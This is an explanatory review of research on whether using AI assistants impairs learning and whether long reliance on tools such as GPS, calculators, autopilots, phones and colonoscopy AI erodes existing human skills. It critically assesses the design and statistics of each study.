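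The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" GPT-4 answered correctly only 51% of the time, so its mistakes might have misled pupils. Bastani and colleagues checked whether pupils did worse on exam problems when GPT-4 tended to get the matching practice problem wrong. Reasoning errors, by far the most common kind, made no clear difference. The researchers concluded that pupils did worse mainly because they used the program as a crutch.

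That is plausible, but the analysis doesn't settle whether copying or wrong answers caused the harm. On problems that GPT-4 always got right, the estimated loss of 3.5 points was not statistically significant. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so a repeat with a current model should find less harm if wrong answers caused part of it, but not if copying caused all of it.

Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan (2026) in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* that he had not expected AI to harm learning. Dolan notes that the experiment covered one subject in one school when chatbots were new, and measured only short-term results. Sungu described the instructions behind GPT Tutor as fairly simple, so a better tutor might improve learning rather than only avoid harming it.

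### Fractions and reading after ten minutes with AI

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 American adults. In the first, everyone got 12 fraction problems. Some people had a GPT-5 assistant that already had each problem and its solution, so they could simply type "answer?" After about ten minutes, the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of them and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

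The researchers acknowledge that this comparison wasn't fair. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass by asking the AI. The exclusions removed 26% of the people without AI but only 3% of those with it, which left more people with weak arithmetic in the AI group.

The second experiment fixed this by testing people on three easy problems before anyone had AI. Liu and colleagues excluded about 12% of each group and analysed the remaining 585 people. Those who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for those who had not (*d* = 0.20). With three final problems, the gap was about a fifth of a problem per person. The AI group also skipped slightly more problems (10%, against 7%), but not significantly so.

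In a third experiment, 168 people answered questions about short texts. On the final questions, which everyone answered unaided, people who had used AI got 76% right and skipped 8%, while those who had worked alone got 89% right and skipped 1%. Both differences were significant. There is therefore good evidence that unaided scores fell after people used AI. The evidence that people give up more easily comes from this experiment and the flawed first one.

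Some of the drop in scores may reflect less effort rather than less learning. Skipped problems counted as wrong, and in each experiment the difference in skipping was about half the difference in correct answers. If people could have solved the extra problems they skipped, about half the loss came from not trying. Their pay didn't depend on their answers, and they had just lost a tool that made the work easy. They might have been willing to try again the next day, but everyone took the test immediately.

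The instructions may also have contributed. In the second experiment, the researchers encouraged people without AI to use pen and paper and to take their time, but gave no such advice to those with AI. People who used pen and paper on the practice problems presumably kept using them on the final ones.

After the second experiment, participants with access to AI said how they had used it. The 61% who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and the 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, close to the 77% solved by people who had no AI. This is weak evidence that hints are harmless, because participants chose how to use the AI, and those who chose hints may have been better at the problems already. The few who had AI but said they never used it solved 89%, well above the group with no AI, although both groups had practised on their own.

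Using AI can't explain that 12-point difference, so people who made different choices probably already differed in ability or effort. The same could be true of people who asked for answers. The groups had scored about equally on the three easy problems at the start, but those may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

### Programmers learning a new library

Most adults doing fractions are refreshing something they learned at school. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 programmers who were learning something new. All used Python regularly, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

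Those who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who had not, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The study was preregistered and the effect was large (*d* = 0.74), but with 26 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.3. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

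Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. The two groups differed most on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, which fits this explanation, although the researchers had not planned to compare question types. If the explanation is right, using AI could weaken the skill programmers need to check AI-written code.

In Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies on one recruitment site, about a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and a quarter still did after a stricter warning. They moved to another site and checked screen recordings. Experiments that only ask people not to use AI may therefore underestimate a real loss in learning, because some of the comparison group may be using it too.

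Shen and Tamkin also used the recordings to sort the AI users into six groups:

| How people used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
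| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the last three averaged about 69%, slightly more than the programmers without AI. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who scored higher may have been more curious about the code. An average based on two people is also almost no evidence about a method.

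In a blog post, Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that people learn less from a task if AI does it, but argues that they might still learn more overall by completing more tasks. On his example, someone who learns 75% as much from each task breaks even after

1 / 0.75 ≈ 1.33

times as many tasks. The quiz scores happen to give almost the same ratio, since 50 / 67 is about 0.75. To break even, AI users would have to work about a third faster, and they didn't come close. Goedecke replies that about half of them spent much of their time retyping the AI's code by hand, and that the others were 25% faster than people without AI. Even that falls a little short. The calculation also assumes that each new task teaches as much as the last, which is unlikely if the tasks are similar.

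He also points out that programmers are paid to deliver working software, not to learn. Shen and Tamkin gave participants even less reason to learn by paying a flat fee and telling them to finish as fast as they could. People who know they will have to maintain the code might use AI differently.

### Finding errors in one's own code

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* tested how well people understand code they have just produced with AI. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one short piece of code on their own and another with a chatbot. For a third task, participants only read the description. The researchers then planted errors in the code for all three tasks and asked participants to find them.

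Participants found 88.5% of the errors in code they had written themselves, 80% in code they had produced with AI and 67% in code they had never seen. They said that remembering the original helped them notice 59% of the errors they found in their own code and 34% of those they found in the AI-assisted code. The generation effect predicts this, though participants still understood code they had produced with AI better than code they had never seen.

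The loss was small compared with the time saved. Participants took about 14.5 minutes to write the code with AI and almost 25 without it. They then took 30 seconds longer to look for errors in the AI-assisted code, so they would have to check it about 20 times to lose the 10 minutes they had saved. But each task was to write a single short method, and participants looked for the errors in the same session. The loss could be much larger relative to the time saved for a large program that someone has to repair a year later.

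### Essay writers and their brain waves

The best-known study of AI and learning is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab. They split 54 people into three equal groups, which wrote essays over three sessions using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just handed in, compared with two people in each of the other groups.

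The difference is too large to blame on the small sample, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT damaged anyone's memory. People who had pasted in sentences had never composed them, so they had less to remember. The search engine users quoted their essays as well as people without tools did, which suggests that the difference came from who wrote the sentences. *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) adds that quoting one sentence is a poor test of learning. Kosmyna and colleagues also asked people about their arguments, which would have been a better test, but didn't report the results.

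News coverage focused on the brain recordings. Kosmyna and colleagues placed electrodes on participants' scalps and calculated how strongly the signals at different electrodes were related. They reported the weakest connections in the ChatGPT group and described the result of relying on AI as "cognitive debt". Such recordings can show that people were doing different mental work at the time. Composing an essay and editing a chatbot's draft are different tasks, so the recordings should differ even if neither task does any harm. The researchers would have needed a test of learning to show that the ChatGPT users had learned less.

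Stanković and colleagues also question the evidence from the brain recordings. The original paper describes up to 1,000 statistical tests without making clear how the researchers corrected for multiple testing. If there were no real differences, about 50 of 1,000 tests would be significant by chance at the usual 5% level. The paper's counts of connections that were stronger in one group than in another also don't measure overall brain activity. The ChatGPT group had stronger connections than the search engine group in some frequency bands, which doesn't fit a simple account where more help means less thinking.

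The claim of a lasting effect depends on a fourth session, for which only 18 people returned. Those who had used ChatGPT swapped conditions with those who had used no tools, and everyone wrote about a topic they had already covered. Because nobody repeated a topic under their original condition, the researchers couldn't separate the effect of switching from the effect of repeating a topic. Stanković and colleagues found that the paper contradicts itself about which group quoted its essays better in that session.

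By one calculation, the study needed about 159 participants, though that assumes a demanding 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, scientists also warned against reading too much into the result. No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. For now, the study adds little to the case that AI impairs learning beyond a vivid example of people not remembering what they didn't write.

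### How secure is the evidence?

In the experiments that compared people who had practised with and without AI, the largest samples showed the smallest losses from unrestricted help:

| Experiment | People | Unaided score after practice without AI | Unaided score after practice with AI | Loss (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Nearly 1,000 in three groups | 32% | 27% | 0.2 |
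| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Same experiment | 32% | 32% | 0.01 |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions, unequal exclusions | 305 | 74% | 57% | 0.45 |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions, corrected | 585 | 77% | 71% | 0.20 |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | 168 | 89% | 76% | 0.42 |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | 67% | 50% | 0.74 |

Learning a new programming library may really be more sensitive to AI help than learning fractions is. But small studies also tend to exaggerate effects, as happened in the research on saving. If the true loss were 0.2 standard deviations, an experiment the size of Shen and Tamkin's would detect it about one time in nine. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 390 people in each group.

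Other randomised experiments found smaller losses or none. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, people who had practised fractions with AI did only slightly worse without it than those who had practised alone. Contractor and Reyes found that students with access to AI scored higher on a later test, although some broke the rules during the test. The board-game players who had AI help were no worse without it.

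Most of these tests also came within minutes or hours. Roediger and Karpicke's results suggest that the loss could grow over a week, while a loss caused by annoyance at having the assistant taken away should disappear. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates still did worse some time after AI-assisted coursework. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million student interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on problems that AI could easily solve, and they later did worse on supervised retention tests. Students weren't randomly assigned to use ChatGPT, so other changes in those years may have contributed. But unlike the short experiments, the analysis covers ordinary study over a long period.

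Reviews of this research can easily mislead if they count work done with AI as learning. Bastani's GPT Base pupils did 48% better in practice but 17% worse on the exam, so such a review could record a benefit where pupils had learned less. Averages also depend on which studies researchers publish. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* that an overall verdict on AI and learning would be premature because of publication bias and large differences in method.

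A meta-analysis of university studies, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no significant differences in results by subject, length of the course, type of task or version of ChatGPT. These factors may still matter, because comparisons between subgroups of studies often have too little statistical power to show a difference.

Some published results may be unreliable. Retraction Watch's *Journal investigating paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* (2026) reports that *Technology, Mind & Behavior* is investigating a paper by S. Baldeo. Sandra Grinschgl, who led the pattern-copying experiments, wrote that the paper's results "appear to be mathematically impossible". She and other critics also said that bars in one figure didn't match their labels, and questioned how the study had recruited around 600 senior leaders and executives. The investigation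 is not a finding of misconduct, but it is a reason not to rely on the paper until the journal has finished.

### Hints, explanations and trying first

AI can help people learn when it explains things to them. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on mathematics problems with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Scores rose by 17% with ChatGPT's help and by about 2% without help. The gains with ChatGPT's help did not differ significantly from those with the tutors' help. This result resembles the older finding about worked solutions. It doesn't contradict the experiments in which people who used AI did worse, because those compared AI with ordinary practice, which in Turkey included a textbook, and let people have the AI finish the problem for them.

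KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* reports on a small experiment in which students learned more than twice as much from an AI tutor in their dormitory as from attending a physics class. The experiment compared the tutor with a class, so it can't show whether the students would have learned as much by working through the same material without AI.

AI can also be useful without supplying any answers. In a five-month programming course at ten schools in Taipei, an algorithm chose the next practice problem for some students, based partly on their conversations with an AI tutor, but the students still had to solve it. Other students got the problems in a fixed order. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn* reports that the personalised order raised exam scores by 0.15 standard deviations.

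People can learn from a finished piece of work if they use it as an example. Kewenig and colleagues describe a study of people practising cover letters. Those who saw high-quality examples written by AI put in less effort during practice but later wrote better letters without help than people who had used web search or received feedback from human editors. This is the best evidence against the strict version of the prediction, that people learn only by doing the work. This result may apply mainly to tasks like cover letters, where a good example shows much of what there is to learn, since a correct answer to a fraction problem shows very little about how to solve the next one.

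Trying a task first, which helped Giebl's programmers, also seems to help people who use chatbots. Kewenig and colleagues cite a study in which students who had to come up with their own ideas before consulting AI did no better on the immediate work, but gained the most on a later task without AI. This approach is easy to test in a classroom and takes only a few minutes per task, but students can easily skip it at home.

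Kewenig and colleagues tried to get people to think before AI wrote anything. They asked 297 people to write two work documents with AI, such as a proposal on whether city employees should have a four-day week. For the first, about half had to fill in panels, which the researchers call metacognitive scaffolds, about their goal, their readers and the steps of the task before the AI produced a draft. Everyone wrote the second with an ordinary chatbot.

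The panels improved the first document slightly (*d* of about 0.3), and people who had used them also wrote a slightly better second one (about 0.2). Three days later, 65% of those who had used the panels could name the topic of their first document, compared with 46% of those who had used only the ordinary chatbot. For the second document, the figures were 54% and 38%.

The improvement in memory is uncertain, partly because only 159 people answered the later survey and the study was not preregistered. People who used the panels spent 28 minutes on the first document, compared with 16 for the others, so they may have remembered its topic because they worked on it longer. Both groups spent about 11 minutes on the second document, which seems to rule out that explanation for the second topic. But the researchers accepted either topic as a correct answer for either document, so someone who remembered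 only the first could get credit for the second.

Everyone in the experiment used AI, so it also can't show whether people with the panels remembered as much as they would have had they written the documents themselves. People with the panels rated the AI as less helpful, felt less in control and found the work more demanding, so many would probably have preferred the ordinary chatbot.

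## Does relying on a tool for years weaken the ability it replaces?

The pupils and programmers who learned less with AI had not yet acquired the skill they were practising. Deskilling affects people who already have a skill, such as a doctor who can spot a small growth without help or a driver who can find her own way across a city.

### Why an hour in the laboratory isn't enough

Nobody loses an established skill in an hour, so the short experiments on trivia and fractions can't detect deskilling. Researchers have to follow people for much longer and compare them with others who don't use the tool, because abilities change with age and experience anyway:

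loss due to the tool = (earlier score − later score, users) − (earlier score − later score, non-users)

Suppose translators who use AI fall from 80 points to 70 over three years on a test without it, while those who don't use AI fall from 80 to 76. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the tool accounts for 10 − 4 = 6 points of the decline. Random assignment would make them alike, but few people would let chance decide whether they use AI for three years. Researchers therefore tend to follow people who chose for themselves, or wait for a tool to break down. A breakdown shows what people can do without the tool that day, but not whether the skill would come back after a week of practice.

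People probably lose some of an ability when they stop using it. In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined results from 53 articles on people who had learned a skill and then stopped using it. After more than a year, performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations, and mental skills had faded more than physical ones. But these people had typically learned the skill only recently and then stopped practising altogether. Someone who uses AI for half her work still practises on the other half, and a skill she has practised for 20 years may fade more slowly. The expected loss therefore depends on how much practice AI takes away and how well people knew the skill beforehand.

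### Drivers and satellite navigation

People who follow GPS along a route learn less about that route than people who use a map. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested whether years of GPS use also weaken the ability to navigate. They recruited 50 adults aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week, estimated each person's lifetime hours of GPS use from detailed questions, and had everyone solve two virtual mazes without GPS.

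In one maze, 12 paths led from a central platform, with landmarks such as mountains and pyramids in the distance. Drivers saw the paths in neighbouring pairs and learned which path in each pair led to an object. The researchers then paired the paths differently. A driver who had learned that an object lay slightly to the right of the pyramids could still find it, but one who had learned to go left on seeing the pyramids would often go wrong. In the other maze, drivers collected objects from eight paths and later drew a map from memory.

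About three years later, 13 of the 50 drivers took the tests again. The table shows how GPS use correlated with scores at the start, and how GPS use between the two rounds of tests correlated with the change in scores. An asterisk marks the results that Dahmani and Bohbot counted as significant.

| Measure | Lifetime GPS hours and score (50 drivers) | GPS hours since first test and change in score (13 drivers) |
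|---|---|---|
| First trial with new pairs | −0.22* | 0.05 |
| Second trial with new pairs | −0.08 | −0.68* |
| Map drawing | −0.22* | −0.52* |
| Landmarks used | −0.21* | −0.32* |
| Landmarks noticed | −0.26* | −0.57 |

The correlations among the 50 drivers are weak. A correlation of −0.22 means GPS use accounts for about 5% of the variation in scores (0.22² ≈ 0.05). Dahmani and Bohbot also used one-tailed intervals. On the usual two-tailed test, a correlation among 50 people has to reach about 0.28 to be significant, and none of these does.

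The follow-up has a better design because it measured the same people twice. But it included only 13 people, so one or two unusual drivers could produce a large correlation. The 95% interval for the strongest result runs from −0.91 to −0.10. The maze results are also inconsistent. Among the 50 drivers, GPS use was associated with lower scores only on the first trial, but in the follow-up it was associated with decline only on the second. Map drawing and landmark use gave more consistent results, so they are better evidence that GPS use matters.

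Bad navigators may use GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot argue against this because drivers who used GPS for more hours didn't rate their sense of direction lower (r = 0.07). But those ratings were a poor guide to ability. Drivers who rated themselves highly learned the first maze faster but did worse once the paths were paired differently, and the ratings had no clear relation to any score in the second maze. People with poor spatial memory could therefore have relied on GPS more without thinking of themselves as bad navigators. In the follow-up, the interval for the correlation between GPS use and changes in self-rated sense of direction ran from −0.92 to 0.98, so the data fit almost any relationship. This evidence is much too weak to conclude that GPS use caused the decline.

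Later studies have mostly found more correlations. *How is GPS used?* lists several in which people who depended more on GPS were worse at learning the layout of new places or at imagining a scene from another viewpoint. These correlations can't show whether GPS weakened these abilities or people who lacked them turned to GPS.

In *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, healthy older adults who used GPS more rated their sense of direction lower, but did no worse on objective tests of navigation. The researchers suggest that less confident people use GPS more, and that these drivers had developed their spatial abilities before GPS became common. If so, GPS may do more to keep young people from learning to navigate than to weaken the ability in people who already have it. Testing this would require a study that follows both age groups for years.

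### Calculators and autopilots

In 1986, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies of calculators in schools and found that pupils who used them alongside ordinary teaching generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills, and average pupils often improved. The exception was fourth grade (about age nine or ten), where sustained calculator use seemed to hold back average pupils' basic skills. Aimee Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis of 54 studies also found no general harm.

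Ellington found the clearest improvement in skills when pupils could also use calculators in the test. When they couldn't, the results were mixed but showed no harm. Tests without calculators are the ones that matter for deskilling, so her results are reassuring but give no reason to expect a benefit. Margondai and colleagues are therefore only partly right to cite both meta-analyses as evidence that calculators improved skills instead of eroding them.

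These pupils also had teachers who went on teaching arithmetic. The meta-analyses don't cover people who no longer have such lessons, such as an office worker who last did long division at 14. The meta-analyses suggest that people can use a tool heavily and keep the underlying skill if someone makes sure they still practise it. The fourth-grade result suggests that this is hardest when the skill is new.

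Airline pilots better represent professionals who already have the skill. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested experienced pilots in a simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. The pilots' manual control of the aircraft was largely intact, but they had more trouble keeping track of their situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Margondai and colleagues describe this result as a template for deskilling.

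This fits the older finding that mental skills fade faster than physical ones. But the study had no record of how well the same pilots performed before they flew with automation, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. If the pattern holds for AI, a programmer might still write correct syntax after years of AI assistance but be slower to work out why a large system has failed.

### A phone on the desk

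Some claims about devices concern thinking in general, not just one skill. *Brain Drain*, a 2017 paper by Adrian Ward, Duke and colleagues, reported that people think less well with their own phone nearby, even when they ignore it. The team proposed that not thinking about a phone uses some of the attention people need for other things. Ward, a psychologist, later ran the experiments on Google and overconfidence.

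In the first experiment, 520 students silenced their phones and left them on the desk, in a pocket or bag, or in another room. They then did sums while memorising letters, a standard test of working memory, and solved ten pattern puzzles. Students whose phones were in another room did better on both tests than those whose phones were on the desk. Yet most students thought the phone's position had made no difference.

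A second experiment, with 275 students, found a similar difference in working memory, of about *d* = 0.4 by a rough calculation from the published statistics. Switching the phone off didn't help. The effect was larger in students who depended more on their phones. Even if it were reliable, this would not show that dependence had weakened their memory, because students could avoid the effect by leaving the phone outside.

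The result has not held up well. *Reexamining the "brain drain" effect* (Ruiz Pardo and Minda, 2022) reports a preregistered direct replication of the second experiment with 511 people, nearly twice the original sample. In that study, the phone's location made no difference to working memory or attention. FORRT's *Brain Drain* entry lists two failed replications, but both are by Ruiz Pardo and Minda and have matching descriptions, so they are probably an early and a final version of one study.

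In 2024, Hartanto, Lua and colleagues combined 33 studies in *The Effect of Mere Presence of Smartphone on Cognitive Functions* and found an average effect of *d* = −0.02 (95% interval −0.06 to 0.01). On the working memory test that Ward's team had used, the effect was −0.13, about a third of the size in the second experiment. After a correction for publication bias, it shrank to −0.04 and was no longer significant. The results section reports 5,866 participants; the abstract reports 4,368, which is the number of records the team's search found.

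In *Does the Mere Presence of a Smartphone Impact Cognitive Performance?*, Parry (2024) ran six meta-analyses on different abilities and found a significant effect only for working memory. That effect was smaller than the original theory implied. Ward told Scientific American that the result supported his view that phones interfere with working memory more than with other abilities. The pattern matches his account, but Parry warned that most of the studies had low statistical power, and Hartanto's correction removes the working memory effect.

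One meta-analysis, *Does the Brain Drain Effect Really Exist?* (Böttger, Poschik and Zierer, 2023), did report an overall harm, but it pooled studies of phones that people ignored with studies of phones in use, including one in which phone calls interrupted medical students during an exam. Interruptions clearly hurt performance, but that doesn't show that an ignored phone does. The direct replication and the two larger meta-analyses are consistent with at most a very small effect on working memory.

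### "Digital dementia"

*A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025) found evidence against the broader fear that a lifetime of digital devices weakens the mind in general and makes dementia more likely. It covered 57 studies of 411,430 adults over 50, whose average age at the start was about 69. People who used computers, smartphones or the internet had 58% lower odds of cognitive impairment (odds ratio 0.42, 95% interval 0.35 to 0.52). In studies that followed people over time, for about six years on average, users also had a lower rate of decline (hazard ratio 0.74, 95% interval 0.66 to 0.84).

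This is strong evidence against a large, general harm from ordinary technology, but much weaker evidence of a benefit, because people whose cognition is already declining may find devices too hard to use. *The Critical Moderating Role of Cognitive Function in Digital Inclusion* cites research in which mental speed and working memory predicted which older adults took up technology.

A made-up example shows how large such a selection effect could be. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people aged 70 have early cognitive impairment. Half of those 200 use the internet, compared with 70% of the other 800, who are healthy, and internet use has no effect on anyone's cognition.

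| | Impaired | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Use the internet | 100 | 560 |
| Don't use it | 100 | 240 |

The odds ratio is then

(100 / 560) / (100 / 240) ≈ 0.43

which is almost exactly what Benge and Scullin found, although the internet neither helped nor harmed anyone in the example.

Following people over time reduces this problem, because researchers can start with people who seem healthy. Some of the problem remains, because mental decline can begin years before a test detects it. In *Does Use of Digital Technologies Help or Harm Cognition among Older Adults?*, Benge and Scullin (2026) found that the association also remained when they took account of wealth, health, education and mentally stimulating activities. But not every study measured these things. Thirty studies adjusted for behaviours related to brain health, 22 for health, 15 for socioeconomic status and 12 for social support.

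Benge and Scullin suggest that technology could also do some good by keeping people mentally active and in touch with others, and by helping them manage daily life with calendars and reminders. Reminders might delay a diagnosis of dementia by helping people cope, without slowing the disease. Delayed diagnosis can't explain the whole association, because about three-quarters of the studies relied on cognitive tests, not diagnoses.

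The journal article says that researchers still need to test the direction of causation. The later policy brief goes further than the same evidence allows, saying that technology use "likely supports cognitive health" and provides public health benefits.

The meta-analysis mainly rules out an alarming precedent for AI. Its studies were published between 2011 and 2024, so they measured little or no chatbot use, and they looked at general mental decline rather than particular skills. For example, a retired accountant could lose the ability to add long columns in her head and still pass every dementia test.

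### Surveys of AI users

Two widely cited surveys from 2025 connect AI use with weaker critical thinking. Michael Gerlich surveyed 666 people and found that those who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking, especially the youngest. Using a statistical model, he attributed the link to cognitive offloading. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. When workers had more confidence in the AI, they reported less critical thinking.

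Gerlich measured AI use and critical thinking at the same time, so people who already disliked difficult thinking may have been the ones who turned to AI. Adding offloading to the model doesn't solve this, because the figures could look the same if people who think less critically also offload more and use AI more. Younger and older people might also differ in education and experience, whatever tools they use.

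Lee and colleagues asked what people did on particular tasks, not what they were able to do. A worker who trusts a chatbot to reformat a table may sensibly give the result only a glance and still be able to examine a legal argument carefully. The survey is useful evidence about how people check AI's work, but it did not measure any skill before and after people used AI.

### Polish endoscopists

The best-known evidence that AI erodes an existing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI systems that mark suspicious spots on the screen have raised this rate in many trials.

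Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with examinations on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

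| Examinations without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 795 | 648 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Examinations that found cancer | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Patients' median age | 62 | 59 |
| Men | 38% | 45% |

The adenoma detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the endoscopists really were missing adenomas, then in about 60 of every 1,000 patients examined without AI, they missed one that they would have found a few months earlier. Marcin Romańczyk, who led the study, told Rogelberg (2025) that the result surprised him and that over-reliance on AI was probably part of the reason for the drop.

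Critics have pointed out that the patients changed. Those examined later were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for both makes the fall in the detection rate slightly larger, moving the odds ratio from about 0.73 in the raw numbers to 0.69. Still, the adjustment only separated patients under 60 from those over 60, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. Some of the fall could come from differences that the researchers didn't measure.

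Margondai and colleagues describe another criticism, that the number of adenomas found per examination didn't fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weak because the number fell by 20%, almost as much as the detection rate (21%), and missed significance because it varies more from patient to patient. A better argument is that the endoscopists found as many advanced adenomas as before. These matter most, but they are usually larger and easier to see, and there were only about 90 in the whole study.

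The most serious weakness is that no endoscopists went without AI over the same months, so the study measured only the change among users, not the change among non-users that also appears in the formula for deskilling. Detection could have fallen because of anything else that affected Polish clinics between autumn and winter, such as a new wave of COVID-19 or heavier workloads. The study took place within a randomised trial, but that trial assigned patients to AI by examination date. It didn't assign endoscopists to work with or without AI, so it can't show how using AI affected them.

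Even if AI caused the fall, its speed suggests a change in behaviour rather than a lost skill. These doctors had worked for decades, and in the months after the AI arrived they still did nearly half of the examinations counted in the study without it. In three months of partial use, they could have got used to waiting for a box to appear on the screen and begun to look a little less hard when there was no box. That seems too short a time to forget what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues also describe an effect on behaviour.

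The two explanations call for different remedies. If the doctors were looking less carefully, a reminder before each AI-free session might help, and their detection should recover soon after they stop using the AI altogether. If they had lost some skill, they would need retraining. Critics note that the study didn't report how long each doctor spent withdrawing the camera, which is when most of the looking happens. Those times would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

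Other results are mixed. An editorial titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a study by Okumura and colleagues "a reassuring signal" that endoscopists learn from AI over the long term. A convincing test would assign some endoscopists to use AI and others to do without it for a year or more, then have both groups work without it for several weeks. The first few days would show the effect of habit, and any gap between the groups that remained would be better evidence of a lost skill.

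### When the AI breaks down at work

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers who answered technical questions by chat. The company introduced an AI assistant at different times for different workers. The assistant suggested replies, which the workers could send, edit or ignore. Sometimes it failed without warning, and the workers had to work without it.

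During these failures of the assistant, workers who had used it still dealt with customers faster than before they got it. The improvement was larger for those who had used it longer. If they had only been copying its suggestions, they should have returned to their old speed or become slower. They seem to have learned from the suggestions, much as people who studied AI-written cover letters later wrote better ones themselves.

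This is stronger evidence than a survey, because the researchers had records of each worker from before the AI was introduced, and nobody chose when the outages happened. It also avoids one problem with the colonoscopy study, since the staggered introduction let the researchers compare workers who had the assistant with workers who did not yet have it. But outages are brief, and a worker may get through an hour without the assistant on what she remembers from that morning. The study also covered months of use, not years.

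The assistant helped new and less skilled workers most. They had little skill to lose and could learn a lot from suggestions based on how the company's best workers wrote. The most experienced and skilled workers gained only a little speed with the AI, and the quality of their work fell slightly. They are the workers most comparable to the Polish endoscopists, so the average result during failures is only limited reassurance about them. A company with the same kind of records could check whether they lose skill by comparing how its best workers handled customers during failures in the first month and during failures a year or two later.
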